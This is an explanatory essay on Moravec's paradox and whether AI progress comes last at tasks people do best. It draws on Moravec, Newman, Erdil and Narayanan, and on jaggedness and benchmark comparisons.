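# Do AI systems surpass people where people are weak, and what does that mean for forecasts?

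## What it means for people to be good at a task

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has always been uneven. Computers passed people at arithmetic in the 1950s, at chess in 1997 and at contest mathematics in the 2020s, yet robots still struggle with household chores that most adults can do. Some researchers infer a general rule that the weaker people are at a task, the sooner machines overtake them. If this rule holds, forecasters could use a list of human abilities to predict the order of future progress. But being weak or strong at a task can mean several different things, and the rule changes with the meaning, as the examples of multiplication, chess and laundry show.

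Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) notes that machines could do it in the 1950s. The gap has grown enormously since. In *The Universal Robot*, a paper from the early 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared two calculations of pi. William Shanks spent several years working out 707 digits by hand, finishing in 1873, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a new computer on a trial run produced more than a billion digits.

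Computers took longer to become good at chess. When Moravec wrote, two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon University played at the level of the world's hundred best players, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But somebody had to type in the moves for the Carnegie Mellon machines. Moravec thought a robot that found and moved ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

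*Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, by the robotics lecturer Wai-keung Fung, describes why folding a shirt is hard for a robot: the shirt may be inside out, another garment may hide a sleeve, and lifting one corner moves all the rest. People shake the shirt out, feel the fabric slip and adjust their grip, mostly without noticing. MPR News (2022) reported that a two-armed system named SpeedFolding folded 30 to 40 garments an hour and succeeded 93% of the time. Earlier robots had averaged three to six garments an hour.

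### Four meanings of human strength

Someone who says people are good at folding shirts may only mean that it feels easy. That feeling is a poor guide to how hard the task is in general. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) attributes many of the field's failed predictions to the belief that what is easy for people is easy in general, and she adds that people are largely unaware of how complicated their own thinking is. Researchers at Google DeepMind had ranked the board game Go among "the most challenging of domains". Mitchell asks for whom it is challenging, and she cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's counterexample of charades, a party game that requires acting, language and a sense of what other players are thinking, and that no machine could play in 2021.

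Saying that people are good at a task may also mean that nearly everyone can do it. Almost every adult can fold a shirt reasonably well, while few people play chess at master level. Erdil suspects that much of the feeling that a task is easy comes from judging it by how far the best performers stand above the median person, which makes a task that everyone does about equally well look easy. Still, a task that nearly everyone can do may not feel easy, such as getting a toddler through the day, which nearly every parent manages but few would call easy.

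Third, people can be good at a task compared with machines, and this can change as machines improve. Around 1990 the best hundred or so chess players could still expect to do at least about as well as any computer. Within a decade the world champion had lost a match to one, though chess players had not got any worse. The comparison also depends on what is measured. According to Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*, the French startup Gobano Robotics claims a 99.5% success rate for a robot that folded towels through an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, at 68% of a human worker's throughput. The robot company Sunday announced a model for household robots in *ACT-2 Preview* (2026). By the company's own figures, given on the website humanoid.guide, 99.0% of 312 T-shirts were folded successfully in homes that were new to the robot. So people are clearly faster, but perhaps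 no longer much more reliable. If the task is the whole job, from carrying the basket to ironing, Fung thinks no robot can yet do it dependably.

Last, people may be good at a task in the sense that they come close to its performance ceiling, the best result any agent could reach with the information available. Moravec used this sense when he wrote of reasoning that "in an absolute sense, we're not very good at it". Nobody noticed, he added, because until recently people had no competition. The ceiling is often hard to locate. It is clear for multiplication, where it is the exact product, given instantly. A folded shirt presumably can't be much neater than a practised person makes it, but nobody knows how fast one could be folded.

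The same task can score high on one meaning and low on another:

| Task | Feels easy | Nearly everyone can do it | People beat the machines of the day | People are near the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally | No | No | No | No |
| Playing chess well, around 1990 | No | No | Yes, the very best players | No, as later machines showed |
| Folding a shirt, 2026 | Yes | Yes | In speed; in reliability, unclear | In neatness, probably; in speed, unknown |
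| Passing information to one another | Yes | Yes | No, if bandwidth is the measure | No |

The bottom row comes from Erdil, who observes that computers exchange information with each other far faster than people can by talking. Talking is effortless and almost universal, but it is a very slow way to move data. Reading is similar. Many language models, the AI systems that process and produce text, can take in 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately.

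One of the four meanings, beating current machines at the task, is useless for prediction because it makes the rule that AI lags where people are strong true by definition. To make a forecast, a researcher has to measure human strength without reference to machines, by how much effort the task takes, how widely people share the skill, or how far they are from the best possible performance. Each of these three measures may or may not predict AI progress, regardless of whether the others do.

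### Human difficulty, AI difficulty and Moravec's paradox

Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people, which researchers measure by how long people take, how often they fail, or how experts rate the task. AI difficulty is how hard the task is for AI systems, which researchers measure by the systems' failure rate or by a score fitted to many models' answers. Both depend on who or what is doing the task, as well as on the task itself. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* points out that psychologists have often confused human difficulty with complexity. Multiplying two six-digit numbers is much harder for a person than recognising a friend in a photograph, but that does not mean multiplication is the more complex operation.

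Much early thinking about AI assumed that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI, and the assumption has persisted. Mitchell quotes the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, whose 2016 rule of thumb was that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Ng's rule uses the time a person needs for a task as a direct measure of how hard it is for AI.

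Robotics gave the first serious reason to doubt this. Moravec recounts that by 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave their computers robot arms, and TV cameras to see with. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether. Moravec rated the robot programs' performance well below that of a six-month-old child.

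Moravec generalized the lesson in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in a passage quoted at length in *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024). He wrote that getting computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers is comparatively easy, but getting them to see and move as well as a one-year-old is hard or impossible. Moravec's paradox is that reasoning tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, while perception and movement are easy for people and hard for computers. His explanation is that evolution has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than reasoning.

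In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker shortened the claim, writing that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". This is a much stronger claim than Moravec's. Taken literally, it means that AI difficulty is the reverse of human difficulty for every kind of problem, while Moravec had only contrasted reasoning with perception and movement. Moravec was also writing about how hard it is to build a machine that does the task at all, which is not quite the same as how often a finished machine fails.

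### Measuring the gap

Moravec estimated that a computer would need to perform a billion calculations per second to match the human retina. He also estimated that the average computer of his day was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. These figures rest on a long extrapolation from a few layers of nerve cells in the retina.

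A recent proposal from Google DeepMind works with test scores instead. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, want to measure jaggedness, the unevenness of an AI system's abilities across tasks when one compares them with people's abilities on the same tasks. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human mean μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that mean:

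z = (x − μ) / σ

A value of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average of the human comparison group, and −1 puts it one below. They then clip the result at a limit, for example 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Without the clip, a task such as ten-digit multiplication would swamp everything else. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values over all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

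J = √( Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² / N )

An index of zero means that the gap between the model and people is the same on every task, whether the model is better or worse than they are. Individual people are also better at some tasks than others, so the comparison uses averages over many people.

Morris and colleagues do the calculation for two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a fifteen-question mathematics contest for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

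| Model | Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two values. It is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for its successor. The successor gained about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles and only 0.3 on the mathematics, so its profile is smoother.

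Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method and do not endorse the two tests. They are right to be cautious, because the mathematics scores come from contestants, whom they treat as experts, while they do not label the puzzle baseline as expert. Moravec's sentence has a similar mismatch, with adults on one side and a one-year-old on the other. If the mathematics baseline were ordinary adults, most of whom would score close to zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3, and its index would rise from 1.50 to about 2.0 with no change in the model.

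Scores on the tests are also capped. A perfect score on the mathematics contest gives a value of 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro had little room left to improve there, and some of the smoothing may simply be a result of the cap. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index of 0.47.

Dividing by the human standard deviation matters most for the tasks at the centre of Moravec's paradox. Where nearly all people score alike, the standard deviation is tiny, so a small shortfall becomes a large negative value. If people fold shirts successfully 99.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, a robot that succeeds 97.5% of the time would fall four standard deviations below them, which the formula clips to −3. A flawless robot would get only +1. In the mathematics contest, by contrast, a model that falls two questions short of the human mean still scores above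 −0.6. The formula therefore incorporates the second meaning of human strength, how widely people share a skill, and will tend to produce large negative scores on things everyone can do, even where the practical difference is slight.

### Order within a domain and order between domains

A domain is a family of tasks that call on similar skills, such as contest mathematics or laundry. Within a domain, AI systems may fail more often on the tasks that people find harder. The company Sunday reported that its folding robot folded all 98 pairs of shorts and 18 of 19 blouses (94.7%), and most people would probably agree that a blouse is harder to fold. This is weak evidence, because the difference comes from a single failed fold.

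Human difficulty may predict AI difficulty within a domain but not across domains. Suppose an AI system fails on 1% of easy math contest problems and 10% of hard ones, and when it controls a laundry robot, it fails on 20% of towels and 40% of blouses. Within each domain, the tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the system. But a good student may need an hour for the hard problem and half a minute for the blouse, while the system fails on the blouse four times as often. Someone who pooled all the tasks could find a weak or negative correlation and wrongly conclude that human difficulty carries no information about AI difficulty.

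Erdil holds that how hard a task is for people correlates at best weakly with how hard it is for AI, but he also rejects the view that the two are unrelated. Both claims can be true. For example, the order of difficulty for people and for AI could match to a different degree within domains than between them.

Whether AI does worse on harder tasks within a domain is therefore a separate question from whether it lags in the domains where people are strong. To answer the first question, researchers need results for both people and machines on many tasks of graded difficulty from the same domain. The jaggedness index cannot help with this when it reduces a domain to one average score. To answer the second, they need many domains and a measure of human strength that applies to all of them. The ranking of domains may well depend on whether that measure is effort, uniformity among people or distance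 from the ceiling.

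## The view that AI comes last to what people do best

One way to judge how good people are at a skill, without comparing them with machines, is by how long natural selection has worked on it. People should be very good by any standard at a skill that has evolved for hundreds of millions of years, and engineers should struggle to match them. If the skill is recent, people are probably clumsy at it without knowing, and machines should overtake them early. Moravec, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman and Erdil have each defended a version of this view, though they differ on why old skills are hard to copy.

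### Moravec's evolutionary explanation

Moravec thought his paradox described a real contrast, and he explained it by how long ago each ability evolved. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on how well they saw and moved, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for that work. The kind of reasoning that chess requires is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) quotes Moravec's *Mind Children*, in which he calls abstract thought "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it". Some critics instead attribute the paradox to which tasks researchers happen to notice.

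The idea goes back to Moravec's doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980). In an appendix, he observed that good eyes and large brains had evolved separately in several groups of animals, including mammals and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a worm-like creature with a few neurons. These animals were all highly mobile. Most of the octopus's relatives are slow shellfish and remained nearly blind. Moravec concluded that moving through the world is a demanding task that rewards general abilities.

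People use mental abilities that evolved for older tasks to perform recent skills. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) describes a clerk who recognises written symbols much as a gatherer once recognised berries and mushrooms. But the clerk has to be more careful, because missing one digit can ruin a whole calculation, while dropping a berry is a small loss. The clerk is also distracted by noises and smells, which the gatherer had to notice to stay alive. According to Moravec, paperwork is tiring mainly because the clerk has to suppress so much mental activity.

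*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) estimates how inefficiently the brain does arithmetic. A person doing longhand arithmetic uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would perform 10¹² calculations a second, a million times as many as an early computer. The brain is organised for seeing and moving, which leaves almost none of its raw power available for arithmetic.

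Moravec blamed the poor performance of robots largely on weak computers. By 2000 he estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion calculations a second, roughly a million times what a personal computer could then do. He expected two or three more decades of progress to close the gap, because computers were growing about ten million times as fast as the largest nervous systems had grown during evolution. In his version of the view, the evolutionary age of skills predicts the order in which machines acquire them, but machines can eventually acquire them all.

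### Newman's scale, from multiplication to running a company

In *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, Newman (2025) uses the explanation to forecast that AI will take longest to catch up at the tasks that suit people best. Newman, who co-founded the startup that became Google Docs, says he realised only when he had almost finished that he had restated Moravec's paradox.

Multiplication is at the bottom of his scale. It is an easy problem that people are very inefficient at solving. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers means multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, which makes a million small products, and then adding up the results. This takes a few million very simple steps. A person would need weeks and would almost certainly make mistakes. The processor in a cheap smartphone can do more of these multiplications in a second than a person could in a lifetime.

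People play chess fairly well, but computers now play it better. Deep Blue needed 480 custom chips to beat Kasparov in 1997, and it won narrowly, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Today Stockfish, a free program running on a laptop, would easily beat Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever. But Newman points out that no chess program can do a human lifetime's work in one second, as a phone can with multiplication. He thinks this is because chess depends partly on judging complex patterns, which human brains do reasonably well, and partly on checking thousands of possible continuations, which they do badly. Modern versions of Stockfish use neural networks to help judge positions and ordinary computation to search through continuations.

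Newman thinks many professional tests have turned out to resemble chess. On the bar exam, AI systems may not have better judgement than a good lawyer, but they make up for it with speed and a vast memory. Running a company and raising a child are much less like chess. In February 2025 nobody would have given either job to an AI system, and Newman did not know whether AI systems would need a new breakthrough to do such tasks or would soon learn to do them anyway.

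The scale is well supported at the bottom and less so further up. For multiplication, Newman can judge people without reference to machines, by comparing what a person does with how little work the problem needs. For chess, he judges people partly by how far machines are ahead. For running a company, his only measure is that AI can't do it yet, which makes the rule circular. Newman also doubts that the brain suits most challenges of modern life any better than it suits chess. If he is right, AI should eventually surpass people at management, as it has at chess, and something other than human talent must explain why it hasn't yet. One possible explanation is his own observation that tasks that are easier to measure are also easier to automate.

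### Erdil's argument from the brain's computing power

Erdil tries to work out which tasks evolution prepared people for. He starts with the brain's raw speed. It has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average. Erdil counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation in an artificial neural network:

10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second

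Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion, which he reached by a different method that started from the retina, is at the bottom of this range. Erdil estimates that a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, has similar processing power.

The first thirty years of life last about a billion seconds. If the brain is a network that learns throughout that time, its total training comes to:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

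Erdil wrote that at the end of 2024 the leading AI systems were already using at least this much computation, and far more data than any person ever sees. He attributes all differences in performance to computation, data and algorithms, so if AI's algorithms were as efficient as the brain's, AI systems would already have been superhuman. They were not, so he concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. Moravec could blame AI's shortcomings on weak computers, but for Erdil that explanation no longer works.

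Evolution might have produced the better algorithms by storing the brain's finished connections in the genome, or by storing instructions for growing a brain that learns them. Erdil rules out the first possibility because the genome is too small. At one byte per connection, the brain holds about 100 terabytes, while he puts the human genome at 400 megabytes. His genome figure is too low. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each carries two bits because it can take one of four forms, which makes 750 megabytes in total. He may have counted only one bit per pair, which would give 375 megabytes.

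The error does not affect the argument, because the genome is too small by a factor of about 130,000 with the right figure and 250,000 with Erdil's. Zador gets a similar result by counting the bits needed for a complete wiring list. Identifying one of 10¹¹ neurons as the target of a connection takes about 37 bits, so a list of 10¹⁴ connections needs 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

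Erdil concludes that the genome can encode only the brain's general architecture, its learning algorithm and some basic instincts. On this view, evolution is comparable to designing a neural network and choosing how to train it, and each person then goes through the training from scratch.

Natural selection should have most improved the skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. A skill has to be old because selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is extremely valuable to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to spread in a laboratory. It has to be valuable because selection only weakly favors improvements that add little to survival or reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while abstract reasoning is too new.

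AI developers can partly make up for worse algorithms with more data. Erdil therefore expects automation to come early where natural selection has done little to improve human ability and data are plentiful. His example is language, which is recent by evolutionary standards and for which a great deal of text exists. Fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots.

His account does better on language than the older ones do. Moravec grouped common sense with perception, and in 2000 he doubted that reasoning programs would acquire comprehensive verbal common sense in the coming decades. He expected robots to build it up from seeing and moving. Zador suggested in 2019 that language and reason might be fairly easy to achieve, but only on a foundation like the one a mouse's brain provides. Language models learned to converse from text without first having anything like a mouse's abilities.

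### What a small genome can pass on

Like Erdil, Zador starts from the limited space in the genome, but he draws a different conclusion. He argues that most animal behaviour is inborn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. The genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, but it can hold wiring rules, and Zador thinks those rules pass on much of the skill itself.

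Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested this idea in artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits. A much smaller network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, played the part of the genome. It was trained to predict the strength of each connection from labels on the two neurons it joined. They alternated between training the two networks, so that the large one ended up with connections that the small one could describe.

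They then built a digit reader from the small network's predictions alone. Before any training of its own, it recognised 94% of new digits, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. When they compressed the connections about 1,000-fold instead of 322-fold, the untrained network still got 79% right.

The human genome would have to compress the brain's connections far more than this, and reading digits is a simple task. The inherited start was also quite specific to digits. When Shuvaev and colleagues used the digit "genome" to start a network that had to recognise clothing, the network learned slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. Still, the experiment shows that a small genome can pass on more than a way of learning.

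Erdil's ordering of tasks can still hold if people inherit part of their ability to see, since they would presumably also inherit the most where a skill is old and valuable. But his comparison of training would be incomplete, because it counts the 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations of a single lifetime and leaves out the training that took place in people's ancestors. The brain's learning algorithm would then be less impressive than it looks, because it starts with much of the work already done.

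### The gap between the median and the best

Nobody can directly measure how much selection a skill has undergone, so Erdil proposes using the variation between people as a proxy, since long selection tends to make people alike. He writes that no one has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's for genetic reasons, but one person could easily be ten times as productive as another in mathematical research. Among people with the same amount of training, a wider gap between the median and the best therefore suggests that a skill has undergone less selection and that AI should take it over sooner. Erdil offers this as one signal among many and admits that it doesn't always work well.

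Erdil expects the abstract parts of mathematics and science to be among the first work automated, along with software engineering, fiction, music and digital art. AI has indeed improved quickly at mathematics and software since he wrote. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons should take longer to automate because it requires dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but Erdil does not think this protects them, since their jobs don't require much skill in perception or movement.

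Erdil and Newman disagree about management. Newman lists running a company among the hardest things for AI. Erdil thinks large-scale management is a new skill that people are particularly bad at, with enormous differences between senior managers. By his logic, large parts of it should be automated fairly early. But he expects law, custom and scarce data to keep people in these jobs, with AI making them much more productive.

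Walking and chess show how the proxy is supposed to work. Commenting on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of Erdil's essay, one reader noted that the fastest marathon takes about two hours, while an ordinary thirty-year-old might walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. The reader added that an ordinary person given 4.5 times as much thinking time would still lose to the best chess players.

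The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, allows a rough calculation. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score per game of:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Comparing this with the marathon requires converting rating points into time. If each doubling of thinking time adds 100 points, closing a gap of D points takes 2^(D/100) times as much thinking time. The 100 is a round number chosen for illustration, and it is probably too high for a weak player, who soon runs out of useful things to think about.

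| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score | Thinking time needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 217 points | 22% | 4.5 times as much |
| 600 points | 3% | 64 times as much |
| 1,350 points | 0.04% | About 12,000 times as much |

The bottom row is roughly the gap between a club player rated 1,500 and a world champion rated 2,850. Part of that gap comes from practice, which Erdil wants to hold equal. But even if two players trained equally and ended up only 600 points apart, the weaker one would need 64 times as much time, far more than the 4.5 times the marathon walker needs. Equal training would presumably shrink the marathon gap too, since record holders train much harder than ordinary walkers.

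However, the result depends heavily on the choice of scale. Someone who walks 10% faster than a rival will win nearly every race. If walkers had Elo ratings too, winning 997 races out of 1,000 would put the faster walker about 1,000 points ahead. That is a wider gap than between many pairs of chess players, even though the two walk at almost the same speed. Ranking tasks by the gap between the median and the best requires a unit that means the same thing for every task, and Erdil doesn't provide one.

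### Practice and the proxy

The condition of equal training is also hard to meet. In the same discussion, Stuart Buck argued that walking, speaking and using our hands seem easy only because we don't remember the early years we spent learning them. Nearly every adult has walked for decades, but very few have spent nearly that long on chess. If learners improve quickly at first and then level off, that much shared practice would make people similar at walking whether or not evolution had specially prepared them for it.

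Writing is only a few thousand years old, which leaves little time for selection, yet most adults in rich countries read fluently after years of schooling. Someone who looked only at the gap between the median reader and the best might well mistake reading for a skill that evolved long ago. Practice can also widen the gap, if talented learners gain more from each hour than others do, so comparing people with equal hours of training doesn't isolate the effect of evolution.

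Buck also objected that physical skill varies enormously, since hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast or a professional basketball player however much they trained. The reader with the marathon figures replied that people have not been doing these sports for very long, unlike walking and running. That may be true, but the proxy was supposed to help identify which skills are old, and this reply requires deciding that before applying it. The age of a skill is also often unclear, because new activities use old abilities, as in the case of Moravec's clerk.

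A small gap may also just mean that a task is trivial. Almost everyone can tell whether a lamp is on, so the best observer hardly does better than the median one. The proxy implies that this should be one of the last things a machine learns to do, but a simple light sensor can do it.

### Whether old skills are well designed

Erdil himself notes that communication is an exception, since it is an old skill yet computers are far faster at it than people. He argues that selection pressure to improve it was weak until human culture began to develop rapidly, because an animal that communicates well gains little if the rest of its species communicates badly. This is plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact. If computers had turned out to be bad at communicating, the age of the skill would have seemed enough to explain it. A real test of the argument would require judging how valuable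 each skill was to our ancestors before looking at how well machines do it.

The argument also assumes that hundreds of millions of years of selection produced something much better than a short period would have. Erdil admits that if evolution found an excellent design early on, the extra time would have added nothing. His evidence that the design kept improving is that AI still performs poorly at some of these tasks, which he concedes isn't decisive. This reasoning is also partly circular, because the argument uses the quality of evolution's design to explain why AI performs poorly.

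Evolution can get stuck with a bad layout, too. Moravec noted in his thesis that the light-sensitive cells in an octopus's eye point towards the lens. In the human eye they point away from it, and the nerve fibres run in front of them and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes the blind spot. Selection has never corrected this, even though sight is among the oldest and most valuable skills. The rest of the visual system may still be superb, but the age of a skill alone does not guarantee that it is well designed.

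Even an excellent biological design may be easy to beat by other means. Newman observes that a racing car is faster than a cheetah, even though cheetahs evolved under intense pressure to run fast. Evolution had to work with flesh and bone, while engineers can use wheels, fuel and steel. Zador draws the opposite conclusion from comparing aeroplanes with birds. A plane flies faster and higher than a bird and carries far more, but it can't swoop silently from a tree to catch a mouse. He argues that building intelligent machines is more like trying to catch the mouse, because people want them to match human abilities very closely.

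How hard physical work is to automate depends a lot on who arranges the surroundings. A factory owner can lay out the building to suit machines, but a household robot has to work in a home that people have arranged for themselves, with stairs, cupboards and clothes on the floor.

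## The view that the pattern comes from which tasks researchers notice

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the pattern Moravec, Newman and Erdil try to explain, that AI lags at what people do best, exists. His essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it can't predict which problems will be easy or hard for AI. He thinks the paradox mostly reflects which problems AI researchers consider worth working on.

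### Four kinds of task

According to Narayanan, a proper test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot the two against each other. Choosing the sample is the difficult part. He sorts all tasks into a two-by-two table by whether they are easy or hard for people and whether they are easy or hard for AI.

Playing tic-tac-toe and measuring the brightness of an image are easy for both people and AI systems. Programmers solve such problems every day without drawing attention to them. Picking hit songs, predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered ancient scripts, and building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that would collect its energy, are hard for both. Researchers have made so little progress on these problems that they rarely discuss them.

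People and AI differ in the other two cells. Narayanan's example of a task that is easy for people and hard for AI is soccer. Researchers like such tasks because people have already shown that the skill is possible. Searching the web is hard for people and easy for AI, and companies spend heavily on it because it makes people much more productive. Narayanan argues that if researchers look almost exclusively at these two cells, they will of course find that what is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa.

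Some of his examples are debatable. A commenter at AI as Normal Technology objected that soccer is difficult to learn, while searching the web is merely slow and boring. "Hard" can mean that a task needs a lot of practice, takes a long time or is unpleasant, and the cell a task belongs in may depend on which meaning is used.

*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, a short forum post, makes a similar argument about memory. The availability heuristic is people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Single-digit arithmetic is easy for both people and computers, but it doesn't come to mind as an example because nobody expected otherwise. The post concludes that how hard a task is for people hardly correlates with how hard it is for AI. It lists protein folding as hard for both, but a commenter noted that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's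 program for predicting the shapes of proteins, now makes its mistakes on extremely hard or unknown cases. So the table describes AI at one moment, and tasks move between its cells as AI improves.

### How leaving out tasks creates a correlation

Suppose there are 100 tasks in each of the four cells. Then half of the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI, and so are half of the tasks that are easy for people. The correlation between human difficulty and AI difficulty is therefore zero.

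Now suppose researchers notice all the tasks in the two mixed cells but only 5 of each 100 in the two matching ones. If a tasks are easy for both, d are hard for both, and b and c are the numbers in the mixed cells, the correlation is:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

With a = d = 5 and b = c = 100, this gives:

φ = (25 − 10,000) / 11,025 ≈ −0.90

The researchers would see an almost perfect reversal that does not exist in the full set of tasks. The same filter could even hide a strong positive correlation:

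| Tasks in each matching cell | Tasks in each mixed cell | True correlation | Correlation if researchers notice 5% of the matching tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 200 | 100 | +0.33 | −0.82 |
| 2,000 | 100 | +0.90 | 0 |

A list of striking examples is therefore poor evidence for the paradox. But the calculation does not show that the true correlation is zero, because the 5% is an invented figure and nobody has measured how strongly researchers' interests affect which tasks they discuss.

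The correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for AI may not have a definite value. Narayanan says that there are endless tasks that are easy for both and endless tasks that are hard for both, so the correlation depends on which tasks are sampled. For example, adding 900 trivial puzzles that are easy for both can raise it from zero to 0.41.

### The tests so far

Some published evidence for the paradox has the weakness that Narayanan describes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Dual Paradoxes* (2025) tests the paradox by listing work that AI does badly, including complex assembly, surgery, plumbing and sport. Because the list covers only tasks that are hard for AI, it can't show whether difficulty for AI correlates with difficulty for people. Surgery is also hard for nearly everyone, not only for AI.

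*CogToM* (2026) tests language models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. It compares how often the models answered correctly with how often two human experts agreed on the answers. On most tasks the two percentages were close. On a few, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while the models scored between 30% and 80%, and on one group the experts always agreed while the models scored below 30%. *CogToM* attributes these exceptions to Moravec's paradox, although the results as a whole are evidence against the paradox.

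Narayanan's claim that nobody has tested the paradox is a little too strong, because researchers have compared people and AI on fixed lists of tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which covers long computer tasks, found that five AI models did badly on 76.3% of the tasks predicted to be hard for people, 57.4% of the medium ones and 44.4% of the easy ones. This is mostly the opposite of what the paradox predicts, though 44.4% is high for tasks that people should find easy. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes that figure to the demands of perceiving and interacting with the screen. The predictions of human difficulty may also be wrong for some tasks.

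*Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares how difficult individual puzzles are for people and for AI models within five families, including mazes, Minesweeper and sudoku. The average correlation between human and AI difficulty was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. The models' correlations with one another were similar, from 0.60 to 0.72. Some results for single families are very uncertain. For example, the correlation between people and GPT on sudoku was 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.58.

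All these tests stay within one domain or a few similar ones, while Moravec contrasted reasoning with perception and movement. A commenter on the forum post suggested how tasks within a domain could have the same order of difficulty for people and AI even if the contrast between domains is real. Difficulty may have a separate scale for each domain, with people's abilities covering only a narrow band of each. On scales from 0 to 10, people might find 8 easy and 9 difficult for recognising objects, but 0.5 easy and 1.5 very difficult for manipulating symbols.

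A computer that could handle anything up to 5 on both scales would solve every symbol problem that people can and fail at every recognition problem that people find easy. Yet within each scale, harder problems would be harder for both people and computers. The commenter added that most problems on any scale go unnoticed because they are either trivial for both or impossible for both. On this view, Narayanan is right about which tasks get noticed, but Moravec's contrast is still real.

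### Tasks that people are paid to do

A forecaster who wants to know how AI will affect employment can ignore tic-tac-toe and Dyson spheres and look only at paid work. Erdil applied the paradox to tasks of this kind. His claim that human difficulty is at best weakly correlated with AI difficulty is already close to Narayanan's, so the selection argument weakens it much less than it weakens Pinker's slogan that the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard.

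*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applies Erdil's ideas to more than 19,000 job tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database whose task list does not depend on what AI researchers find interesting. Three AI models rated each task from 0 to 2 on four factors: how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much the task relies on know-how that people can't easily put into words, and whether the brain has better algorithms for it. Schaal averaged the four ratings and gave double weight to tasks central to an occupation. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least.

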